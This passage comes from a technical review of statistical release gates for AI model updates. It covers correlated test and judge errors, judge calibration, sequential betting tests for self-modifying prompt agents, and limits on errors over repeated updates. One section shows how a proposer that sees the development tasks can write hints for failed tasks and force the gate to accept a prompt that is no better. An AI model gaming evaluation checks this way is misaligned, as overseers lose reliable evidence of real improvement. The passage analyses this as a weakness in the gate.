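where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance of passing at least $r$ of $k$ tests is then an ordinary binomial probability. Averaging it over $\theta$ gives $q$ for bad candidates and $s$ for good ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, a bad candidate whose $\theta$ is 2 passes each test 75% of the time and all of 12 tests 3% of the time. With independent tests, a bad candidate would pass all 12 about once in two million attempts.

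Pollanen calls the good share of releases the precision of the gate. With $\Omega$ bad candidates for every good one,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \Omega\,q/s}, \qquad \text{so precision} \ge \tau \text{ requires } \frac{q}{s} \le \frac{1-\tau}{\tau\,\Omega}.$$

To reach 99% precision when $\Omega = 100$, the gate must pass bad candidates at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it passes good ones.

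Pollanen proves that when $\rho$ is the same for good and bad candidates, every additional pass the gate requires raises its precision. A team that looked only at precision would therefore always require all the tests, which can be very wasteful. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99.6% precision and keeps practically every good candidate. Requiring all 20 gains less than half a percentage point of precision and rejects 64% of the good candidates. Pollanen's rule is to choose the smallest $r$ that meets the target. No stricter gate can keep more good candidates, since anything that passes a stricter gate also passes a more lenient one. If no $r$ meets the target, the team should conclude that the suite isn't good enough, and not fall back on requiring every test. (The rule is for noisy tests of a single requirement. Separate mandatory requirements, such as no loss on any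 slice, still each need their own pass.)

Correlation removes most of this freedom. In Pollanen's comparison at $\rho = 0.3$, no gate with up to 40 tests reaches 99% precision, and with 80 tests only the gate that requires passing all 80 does. The next table shows how many tests a pass-all gate needs to reach 99%.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Tests needed for 99% precision | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
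| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

In this model, adding tests of the same kind can always raise the precision of a pass-all gate, but each added test also rejects some good candidates. As the suite grows, the share of good candidates that pass every test goes to zero.

### An error in an unmeasured number

Pollanen's example is a training run with 500 checkpoints, ten of them good, and a suite of 12 tests with the same error rates as before. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2. The table compares the results under that assumption with the results if the correlation is actually 0.4.

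| Passes required | Precision at 0.2 | Expected bad releases at 0.2 | Precision at 0.4 | Expected bad releases at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 0.569 | 7.2 | 0.265 | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 2.3 | 0.402 | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.4 | 0.616 | 4.3 |

At a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4, no gate using these 12 tests reaches 99% precision, meaning that 99% of released checkpoints are good. If the tests were independent, requiring 11 passes would be enough and would release 88% of the good checkpoints. At a correlation of 0.4, requiring all 12 passes releases only 4.3 of the 490 bad checkpoints on average. This false-release rate of 0.9% is far below the usual 5% limit, but 38% of the released checkpoints are bad. Reaching 99% precision for this pool by requiring checkpoints to pass every test would take 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

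Pollanen presents these numbers as model calculations, not measurements of any real gate. The model gives every test the same error rates and has only one shared factor, but a real suite might contain several groups of tests that fail together for different reasons.

Studies of automated judges show that their errors can be strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families classify how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Using judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from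 small open models, and 0.56 among three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only about 0.07, but a panel that mixed them was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

A team can't put these correlations into Pollanen's formula, because they compare right and wrong verdicts across questions, while $\rho$ concerns hidden scores across candidate models. The correlation between pass/fail results is also lower than the correlation between the scores behind them. For two tests that candidates pass half the time, a $\rho$ of 0.5 produces a correlation of only 0.33 between the results. Public leaderboards can't supply $\rho$ either, because they mix good and bad models. Good models do well on most tests and bad ones do poorly, so scores correlate across the mixed group even if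 the tests' errors are independent. To estimate $\rho$, a team has to know which candidates are good and measure the correlation separately for the good and the bad ones.

### A certificate from labelled models

A team with enough labelled candidates can skip the hidden-score model. Pollanen describes a procedure that uses the exact binomial bounds from the judge-based test.

1. Fix the tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of $J$ gates, for instance requiring 15, 16 or 17 passes out of 20.
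2. Collect independent samples of good and bad candidates that resemble the ones the gate will face, and run the tests on all of them.
3. For each gate, compute an upper bound $U$ on $q$ and a lower bound $L$ on $s$, each with error probability $\delta/(2J)$.
4. Choose the most lenient gate for which $L/(L + \Omega U)$ is at least $\tau$.

By the union bound, all $2J$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the team can choose a gate after seeing the results. The team also has to know $\Omega$ or an upper bound on it. Samples of good and bad candidates collected separately contain no information about how common each kind is.

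The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Pollanen calculates that the team needs about 221,000 labelled bad candidates, none of which passes, for 99% precision with 100 bad candidates for every good one ($\Omega = 100$), 20 gates on the shortlist, $\delta = 5\%$ and a lower bound of 30% on the good candidates kept. About 600 would be enough for 90% precision with nine bad candidates for every good one, a single gate and a lower bound of 50% on the good candidates kept. In both cases the labelled candidates must be independent, and checkpoints from one training run may not be.

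A team could use fewer labels by checking only the candidates that the gate releases. If 299 independent releases from one fixed gate all prove good, the exact 95% upper bound on the bad share is 1%, and the team doesn't need to know $\Omega$. In Pollanen's example, however, the gate would have to test about 100,000 candidates to release that many. Either way, the certificate applies to a random release from the pool, not to the release a team later picks as its best.

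### Answers to tasks that a workflow cannot solve

The same question arises for the draft-and-revise workflows that Cho and Sun study. Their method limits the false-release rate on tasks that a workflow can't reliably solve, but users care about the release-conditional failure rate, the probability that a released answer is wrong. Let $\pi_0$ now be the share of tasks beyond the workflow, $s$ the probability that it releases an answer to a task it can solve, and $f$ the share of those answers that are wrong. If the false-release rate is at most $\alpha$, then

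$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{released}) \le f + (1-f)\,\frac{\pi_0\,\alpha}{\pi_0\,\alpha + (1-\pi_0)\,s}.$$

To prove this, Cho and Sun count every answer to an unsolvable task as wrong. The failure rate is then at most $f$ for releases on solvable tasks and 1 for releases on unsolvable ones, and Bayes' rule gives the proportion of releases in each group. Limiting $\alpha$ does not limit $f$, because a workflow can release a wrong draft two steps before it would have reached the right answer.

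The method for limiting $\alpha$ starts from a pool of wrong answers that the workflow's checker scored highly. It ranks each new answer against this pool and converts the rank to a p-value with the same formula as the memorisation test. It then combines the p-values from successive drafts into an e-process, a running measure of evidence explained in the section on repeated updates, and releases an answer when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$.

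Cho and Sun tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model that wrote ten programs in turn for each problem. The checker ran 30 tests on each program, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. For 30 of the 178 problems, none of the ten programs was correct, so these problems counted as unsolvable. Cho and Sun report the solvable and unsolvable problems separately, and the last column combines them.

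| Stopping rule | Releases on 30 unsolvable problems | Releases on 148 solvable problems | Wrong programs among all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence, $\alpha$ = 20% | 1 | 119 | 1 of 120 |
| Accumulated evidence, $\alpha$ = 10% | 0 | 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Accumulated evidence, $\alpha$ = 5% | 0 | 110 | 1 of 110 |
| One p-value at or below 20% | 2 | 147 | 6 of 149 |
| One p-value at or below 10% | 0 | 0 | none released |
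| High score that has stopped changing | 7 | 138 | 11 of 145 |
| Low uncertainty in the model's output | 23 | 116 | 37 of 139 |

A single p-value could never be as low as 10%, because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score had a p-value of 14.6%. Accumulating evidence over several steps overcame this limit but took longer. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the workflow released its answer to a solvable problem after 6.3 steps on average.

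The failure rates are low partly because the model could solve most of the problems. With $\alpha = 10\%$, $s = 77\%$ and $f = 0$, the bound on the release-conditional failure rate is 2.6% when 17% of tasks are unsolvable, as here, but it would be 54% if 90% were unsolvable. Thirty unsolvable problems are also too few to test the limit closely, since no false releases in 30 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

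### The dominance assumption

The false-release limit assumes that on an unsolvable task, whatever the workflow has done so far, its next answer is no more likely to score at least $x$ than an answer drawn uniformly at random from the pool of wrong answers. If this holds for every $x$ at every step, the guarantee is conditional on the particular pool the team collected, unlike the memorisation test's guarantee.

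Cho and Sun chose the pool to make the assumption plausible. When they included every wrong program, 42% of the p-values for wrong programs on separate unsolvable problems were 0.2 or lower, though valid p-values should be that low at most 20% of the time. Keeping only the top 55% of scores reduced this to 11%. But this check combines all the steps, and the assumption has to hold at each step given the ones before it.

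One of Cho and Sun's examples seems to violate the assumption. The task was to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. The model wrote ten wrong programs, and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, a score of 0.967. About 21% of the pool scored at least that high, so the assumption allows at most a 21% chance of such a score at each step. Once the model was repeating the same mistake, the chance was probably close to 100%. Each repetition multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, although it gave no new reason to trust the answer. After ten steps the evidence was 5.47, below the threshold of 10 for a 10% limit, and Cho and Sun present the case as a success. At the same rate, the evidence would have crossed that threshold at step 14. It had already passed 5, the threshold for a 20% limit, so this task must be the one false release in the first row of the table.

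Cho and Sun also prove a bound for small departures from the assumption. If the distribution of p-values is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and one step can multiply the evidence by at most $M$, the false-release rate after $T$ steps is at most $\alpha(1+M\epsilon)^T$. In their experiment, a perfect score multiplies the evidence by 1.56, so a departure of 5 percentage points at each of ten steps could roughly double the false-release rate. For a model that keeps repeating one mistake, the departure is much larger and the bound is useless.

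### Bounding the errors among accepted verdicts

A team that can label thousands of examples can instead apply its acceptance rule to a labelled sample and count the errors among the examples it accepts. That count already reflects the base rate and the power, so the team doesn't need to estimate them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this approach for a language model that judges whether answers to factual questions are correct.

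The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge, and the system accepts it if the judge's uncertainty is at most $t_1$. Otherwise the system searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is at most $t_2$, and abstains if not. The aim is to choose thresholds such that

$$\Pr\big[R(t_1,t_2) \le \alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad R(t_1,t_2) = \Pr(\text{verdict wrong} \mid \text{accepted}),$$

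where the outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. They call $R$ a false discovery rate, though it is the chance that a single accepted verdict is wrong. An earlier method by the same researchers, *SCOPE* (2026), limits the expected share of errors among accepted verdicts when a judge compares two responses.

For any fixed pair of thresholds, the accepted calibration examples are independent draws with error probability $R$, so the exact binomial upper bound on $R$ applies. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the thresholds qualify if the judge made at most 13 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, or 66 in 400.

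Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on answers from two models, using four sets of 2,000 questions. They repeatedly split each set at random, using half for calibration and half for testing. In all 32 combinations, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was within the chosen limit. Web search let the system accept many more verdicts. With a 20% limit and Qwen3-8B judging its own model's answers, the share accepted rose from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With a 5% limit, the system could accept no more than 21% of any judge's verdicts on any set.

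An average error rate at or below the target is not enough to show that the stated guarantee holds. With a 20% limit, the average error rate was often 18%, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points across splits. By a normal approximation, between 2% and 16% of splits would exceed the limit, while the guarantee allows 5%. Some of the variation across splits comes from chance in the test halves. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a more suitable measure for a related method, the share of 1,000 random splits that meet the target. With one set of judges, its best results ranged from 51.6% to 94.8% across four datasets, while the guarantee required 90%.

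Also, a small language model, not a person, labeled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with reference answers. When Badshah and colleagues replaced the model with exact string matching, one judge's accepted share on Natural Questions at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero.

For a release decision, the error rate among all accepted verdicts can be misleading, because its errors include good answers that the judge rejected. Suppose the system accepts 80 "incorrect" verdicts, four of them wrong, and 20 "correct" verdicts, six of them wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, but 30% of the released answers are wrong. A team that releases every answer the judge passes should calibrate on the accepted "correct" verdicts alone.

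The most serious gap is in how the system chooses its thresholds. It searches all pairs of uncertainty values in the calibration set and, among those whose bound is below $\alpha$, picks the pair that accepts the most verdicts. The bound is valid for any pair fixed in advance, but not for a pair chosen by this search. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that certifying the chosen pair requires a correction for the search, but their main results don't include it.

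The correction divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs, so that the guarantee covers the chosen thresholds. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted without and with the correction, again for Qwen3-8B judging answers from the same model.

| Question set | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% → 1% | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% |
| PopQA | 87% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
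| Natural Questions | 2% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 82% → 5% |
| HotpotQA | 4% → 0% | 49% → 0% | 74% → 30% |

A calibration set of 1,000 questions can produce a million pairs, so the correction reduces $\delta$ from 5% to 0.000005%. To certify a 10% limit, the system then needs at least 160 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 29 for a single fixed pair. Badshah and colleagues reply that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts, and that the uncorrected thresholds controlled errors well in practice. They are probably right that it is too strict, but they don't prove a guarantee for the thresholds they used.

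A team can avoid needing most of the extra labels by searching over fewer pairs. If it fixed a shortlist of 20 pairs before calibration, 57 accepted verdicts without an error would be enough for a 10% limit. It could also choose the pair using half of its labels and compute the bound using the other half.

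## Repeated updates and continuous checking

Many teams update a system repeatedly and watch the results as they arrive. Some agents rewrite their own instructions and keep the changes that score well. Most of the tests described so far assume that the team fixed the number of tasks in advance and checked the result once. A team that checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will get false positives more often than the test's significance level suggests, and each update adds another chance of error.

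### A 5% test checked after every task

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so a Type I error is a false release. The team applies a one-sided exact McNemar test at the 5% level after every discordant pair and releases the candidate the first time it passes. An equally good candidate can pass by winning the first 5 pairs, which has probability 3.1%. Otherwise, it can still pass with 7 wins out of 8, 9 out of 11, and so on. The total chance of a false release is 5.1% by the 8th pair and 9.9% by the 20th. With a single test at the 20th pair, the chance would be 2.1%.

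The false rejection rate grows with the number of looks at the data. In simulated coin flips in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five looks at a nominal 5% test gave 16.5% false rejections. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% for 100 looks at a comparison of two groups of pupils, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports about 35% for a survey checked every ten respondents, up to 2,500. With unlimited data, the rate can reach 100% (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015). This happens because a chance difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrives and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

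### Betting on the disagreements

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes a release gate for self-modifying agents that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The gate treats the test as a betting game. It starts with wealth $E_0 = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth on the candidate winning each discordant pair:

$$E_i = \begin{cases} (1+\lambda)\,E_{i-1} & \text{if the candidate passes and the incumbent fails,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,E_{i-1} & \text{if the incumbent passes and the candidate fails.}\end{cases}$$

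Tasks on which the models agree leave the wealth unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the tasks run out first, the gate keeps the incumbent.

The wealth is an e-process. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. An e-process is a running version of this, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever testing stops. To see that the wealth has this property, let $p_i$ be the probability that the candidate wins pair $i$, given all the earlier pairs. Then

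$$\mathbb{E}[E_i \mid \text{past}] = E_{i-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda(2p_i - 1)\big) \le E_{i-1} \quad \text{if } p_i \le \tfrac12.$$

Under the null, no bet is favourable, so the wealth can't be expected to grow.

Ville's inequality turns this into an error limit. Imagine that the gate stops betting when the wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$, and call the resulting wealth after $n$ pairs $S_n$. Before stopping, each bet leaves the expected wealth the same or lower, and after stopping nothing changes, so $\mathbb{E}[S_n] \le 1$. If the wealth has reached the threshold, $S_n$ is at least $1/\alpha$, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

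$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}[S_n] \ge \frac1\alpha \Pr(\text{threshold reached by pair } n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Pr(\text{threshold reached by pair } n) \le \alpha.$$

This holds for every $n$, so the chance of ever reaching the threshold is also at most $\alpha$. A team can stop early, or add tasks after an inconclusive result and continue from the current wealth.

PACE uses a stake of 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to $1.5^7 = 17.1$, just short of the required 20, and eight bring it to 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins in total, and with two losses it needs eleven. The table compares this gate with the exact test over 20 discordant pairs.

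| Rule | Accepts an equally good candidate | Accepts one that wins three quarters of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test, once at pair 20 | 2.1% | 62% |
| Exact test, after every pair | 9.9% | 77% |
| Betting test, after every pair | 2.1% | 53% |

With unlimited pairs, the betting test would accept an equally good candidate about 4% of the time. This is slightly below 5% because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

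The stake affects power but not validity. If the candidate wins a share $p$ of disagreements, the wealth grows fastest with a stake of $2p - 1$, so 0.5 is ideal for a candidate that wins three quarters of them. With that stake, the wealth tends to shrink if the candidate wins fewer than about 63%. A candidate that wins 60% has at most a 49% chance of being accepted, even with unlimited tasks. With a stake of 0.2, it would eventually be accepted, after roughly 150 disagreements. A team that doesn't know what $p$ to expect can run several stakes side by side and average their wealth, since the average is also an e-process.

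### From each bet to the whole test

The proof assumes that at every step, given everything seen so far, the candidate's chance of winning the next pair is at most one half. The pairs need not be independent. But the resulting 5% limit is an average over everything that could happen during the test, and it does not hold given the evidence so far. Suppose an equally good candidate has won its first six pairs, which brings the wealth to 11.4. From that point, Ville's inequality limits its chance of acceptance to $11.4/20$, or 57%. The overall limit is still 5% because such a run is rare.

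Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, take the same step for systems whose failure rate changes with what has happened before. They define the risk of each decision as its expected loss given the history, and average these risks over the stream. Each observed loss minus its conditional risk then has mean zero given the past, however strongly the losses depend on each other. For pass/fail losses this gives the p-value

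$$p = \exp\!\big(-2N(r_0 - \hat R)^2\big)$$

when the observed failure rate $\hat R$ over $N$ decisions is below the limit $r_0$. With 1,000 decisions and a limit of 10%, the observed rate must be at most 6.1% to certify the system at the 5% level. The team must fix $N$ in advance, so this test doesn't permit early stopping. It also certifies only the average risk over the decisions already made, which may differ from next month's risk.

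### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn compared the betting gate with greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score on the development tasks. The agents were three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A separate language model proposed edits to their prompts. All the acceptance decisions used the same 40 development tasks. ZayxShawn audited each accepted change on a separate set of 120 tasks and counted it as false if it didn't raise accuracy there.

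In one set of runs, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. The smallest model was too weak for this test.

| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | Betting gate | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
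| 3B | Betting gate | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The figures are averages over five runs. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as the betting gate, though the gate used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. The gains from greedy acceptance on the 3B model varied widely between runs, so the 20-point difference could be due to chance.

In the other set of runs, there was no planted improvement and the agents answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labelled 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting gate accepted about one change across three runs for each of the two smaller models, and none for the largest. ZayxShawn reports a false rate of 33% for the two smaller models. With only one accepted change per model, this must be an average over the three runs, so both accepted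 changes were false. Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions.

The near absence of false acceptances is largely due to the small number of tasks. A candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses to reach a wealth of 20. On one pass through 40 tasks, that means an observed gain of at least 20 percentage points, and most useful prompt edits probably achieve far less. ZayxShawn also reports that the gate found the planted improvement at every error limit from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 development tasks. This is expected for a gain of 57 points. With a weaker handicap, worth about 18 points, the gate gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the changes that greedy acceptance let through were false.

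ZayxShawn makes clear that the guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a proposer offers 200 useless candidates, each with up to a 5% chance of acceptance, the gate may accept up to ten on average. If the tests were independent and each had the full 5% error rate, at least one false acceptance would be almost certain.

### Reusing the development tasks

Even the limit for each candidate requires tasks that did not influence that candidate. In PACE, every new candidate is an edit of the current prompt, which was determined by earlier decisions on the same 40 tasks. ZayxShawn argues that reusing the tasks does not compound errors as it does under greedy acceptance, but treats the effect on the whole loop as "an empirical matter" and does not prove anything about it.

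The limit can fail completely. Suppose a proposer sees which development tasks the incumbent failed and writes a prompt with hints for eight of them. The new prompt wins those eight pairs and leaves the other results unchanged, so the gate is guaranteed to accept it, even though it is no better on any other task.

Reusing a development set also causes problems when the proposer sees none of its results. Suppose the incumbent's true pass rate is 80%, but it happened to pass only 28 of these 40 tasks. A score this low or lower occurs on about 9% of development sets. A new prompt with the same true pass rate, whose failures are unrelated to the incumbent's, will win about 63% of their disagreements on this set. With the expected 15 disagreements, the gate accepts it roughly 10% of the time, compared with 1.4% if each disagreement were a fair coin flip. Every other such candidate tested on this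 set has the same advantage. As with a judge's calibration set, the average false acceptance rate over all possible development sets may be acceptable while the rate for the team's own set is too high.

However, a candidate that wins by luck becomes an incumbent that is hard to beat on the same tasks, as with checkpoints. This limits further false acceptances but also blocks real improvements.

The experiments hardly test the claim. The gate accepted at most about one change per run, so its decisions carried very little information about the development tasks into later candidates. A better test would use a long run with many modest improvements and a proposer that reads the agent's mistakes. Until someone runs such a test, a team that wants the stated 5% limit should test each candidate on new tasks.

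### Labelling disagreements as traffic arrives

DISCERN, the protocol in Balachandran's work on labelling only disagreements, is designed to use new traffic. Both models process each request, but only the incumbent's answer is used. Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's failure rate minus the incumbent's. The protocol can reach a verdict of "safe", meaning that $\Delta$ is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, or "regression", meaning that $\Delta$ is above zero. Both are true when $0 < \Delta < \varepsilon$, and the team acts on whichever the evidence establishes first.

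As in McNemar's test, only the requests on which the models disagree affect $\Delta$. If they disagree too often for the team to certify the update without labels, people label a random sample of those requests. Let $D$ be 1 if only the candidate fails, $-1$ if only the incumbent fails, and 0 otherwise. If people label each disagreement with probability $\pi$, the protocol records

$$Z = \begin{cases} D/\pi & \text{for a labelled disagreement,}\\ 0 & \text{for every other request.}\end{cases}$$

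The average of $Z$ is $\Delta$, because dividing by $\pi$ makes up for the disagreements nobody labelled. Suppose the models disagree on 500 of 10,000 requests and people label a quarter of these, or 125. If the candidate alone fails on 40 of the labelled requests and the incumbent alone fails on 30, the estimate of $\Delta$ is $4 \times (40 - 30)/10{,}000$, or 0.4 percentage points.

The probability of labelling a request may depend on anything known before the label, including a judge's assessment of which disagreements look suspicious. A bad judge then wastes labels but can't invalidate the verdict. The probability must not depend on the outcome itself, so the estimate is biased if staff label a request because a user complained about it.

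DISCERN reports its estimate as a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true $\Delta$ with a joint probability of at least 95%. The team can therefore check the interval after every request and act as soon as it lies below $\varepsilon$ or above zero. To build the sequence, the protocol in effect runs a betting test against every possible value of $\Delta$ and drops a value once the evidence against it is strong enough.

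Balachandran replayed 4,290 streams of data for pairs of models with known differences. The intervals excluded the true difference in one stream, a rate of 0.02% against the permitted 5%. The intervals are evidently much wider than necessary, so the protocol uses more labels than it needs to. It still flagged 651 of 660 streams in which the candidate was worse by at least 2 points, typically after about 960 requests. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 streams where the candidate was no worse.

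These results assume that the difference between the models stays constant. When Balachandran made the difference drift, the intervals missed the running average in 6.4% of streams with gradual changes and 15.9% of streams with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests lowered these rates to 0.01% and 6.5%, counted per 2,000-request period instead of per stream.

The tests with language models covered only classification. Balachandran extends the theory to scores that change smoothly with a model's numerical output, but not to open-ended text graded by a judge. PACE can take a judge's preferences between two answers as its wins and losses, although its guarantee then concerns what the judge prefers. (Changes in the judge itself need separate monitoring.)

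### Error limits for a sequence of updates

To limit errors over a whole run, a team can divide one error budget among all its attempts. If attempt $k$ has level $\alpha_k$ and the levels add up to at most 5%, the union bound limits the chance of any false acceptance in the run to 5%. Only equal shares require the team to know the number of attempts in advance, though ZayxShawn raises this as an objection to such corrections in general. Balachandran uses shares proportional to $1/k^2$, whose sum is finite even for an endless series. The table shows how many straight wins PACE's gate would then require from the start.

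| Attempt | 5% for each attempt | 5% split equally over 100 attempts | 5% split in proportion to $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| 10th | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| 100th | 8 | 19 | 32 |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of $k$, but 32 straight wins are out of reach on 40 tasks.

Balachandran's argument also requires each audit to use new traffic, so that the audit's error limit holds given everything that led to the candidate. Balachandran adds that the overall limit holds even if audits share traffic, because the union bound doesn't require independence. This is true only if each audit still meets its own limit, and an audit may not meet it if a developer studied the shared traffic before building the candidate.

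If the list of comparisons is fixed in advance, a team can reuse the budget from comparisons it has settled. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank robot control policies. It calculates p-values that stay valid at any stopping time and applies the sequential graphical testing described earlier, which passes the budget of each rejected null to the remaining ones. This keeps the chance of any wrong ranking decision in the whole evaluation below the chosen limit. The paper reports that the method needs up to 50% fewer robot trials than other rigorous methods.

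Online FDR methods allow more errors when a team makes more discoveries. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, a team spends part of its error budget on each test and earns some back with each rejection. One simple rule keeps the total spent so far at or below $\alpha(1 + R)$, where $R$ is the number of candidates accepted so far. Given the past, a useless candidate passes test $t$ with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Adding these probabilities over the run and averaging gives

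$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \alpha_t\Big] \le \alpha\,\big(1 + \mathbb{E}[R]\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{1 + \mathbb{E}[R]} \le \alpha,$$

where $V$ is the number of false acceptances. This ratio, the modified online FDR, compares two averages over many possible runs, and a single run can have a much larger share of errors. With 200 useless candidates and no good ones, the rule permits about 0.05 false acceptances on average, compared with ten under a separate 5% limit for each. If the team also accepts 20 real improvements, it permits about 1.1.

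A team that goes a long time without accepting anything runs out of error budget, and its tests become too strict to pass. ZayxShawn tried one online FDR method and concluded that the gate was better without such a correction, because with a 1% limit the method missed the planted 57-point improvement entirely. The result may equally mean that 40 reused tasks are too few to support a guarantee for a whole run.

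### Decline through tolerated losses

A system can get much worse over repeated updates even if every release decision is correct. If each update is allowed to lose up to 1 point, 20 updates can lose almost 20 points without any false release. Drug trial researchers call this bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the previous one.

The divided error budget rules out, with high probability, any update that loses more than its tolerance. It does not rule out bio-creep, as Balachandran claims it does, because updates that lose slightly less than their tolerances are correctly judged "safe" and their losses can add up. To limit the total loss, the team would also have to limit the sum of the tolerances. If no verdict is false and the tolerances are $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$, the total loss is below their sum. Limiting the loss over 20 updates to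 2 points would mean a tolerance of 0.1 points for each update, and at a given rate of disagreement this could require about 100 times as many labels as a tolerance of 1 point.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem for diagnostic software that a manufacturer updates after approval. (They are a different group from the Feng and colleagues who designed the judge-based test.) An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. In their simulations, the measures were sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it classifies correctly), and the non-inferiority tolerance was 5 percentage points.

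In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under a policy that compared each update with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from about 79% to 72%, and specificity fell by the same amount.

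Comparing every update with the original version prevents that decline but allows another. When proposals first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy let the software lose much of what it had gained. The software's final sensitivity was 75%, versus 80% under the policy of comparing each update with the latest version.

Jean Feng and colleagues therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Their first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. The levels of all tests that are still running or ended within the window must add up to at most $\alpha$, so a test's level can be reused once the test leaves the window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 periods, which would allow roughly 2.5 over 200 periods. An unlimited window would give a guarantee for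 the whole run, but levels could never be reused.

Their second policy applies the idea behind online FDR. The manufacturer earns extra budget whenever an approved version is clearly better than the previous benchmark. Ordinary approvals earn no extra budget, because the manufacturer could otherwise accumulate it by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

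Both policies prevented the decline in the first simulation and kept sensitivity at about 78%. They were somewhat slow to adopt good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, sensitivity under them averaged about 75% to 76% over the period, compared with 77% under the policy that used only the latest version.

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
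| PACE | Chance of a false acceptance | Each decision |
| Divided budget, as in DISCERN | Chance of any false verdict | The whole run |
| AnyRank | Chance of any wrong ranking decision | The whole run, for a fixed list |
| Online FDR, modified | Expected false acceptances relative to expected acceptances | An average over possible runs |
| Feng and colleagues, first policy | Expected number of bad approvals | An average for each window |
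| Feng and colleagues, second policy | Expected bad approvals relative to expected new benchmarks | An average for each window |

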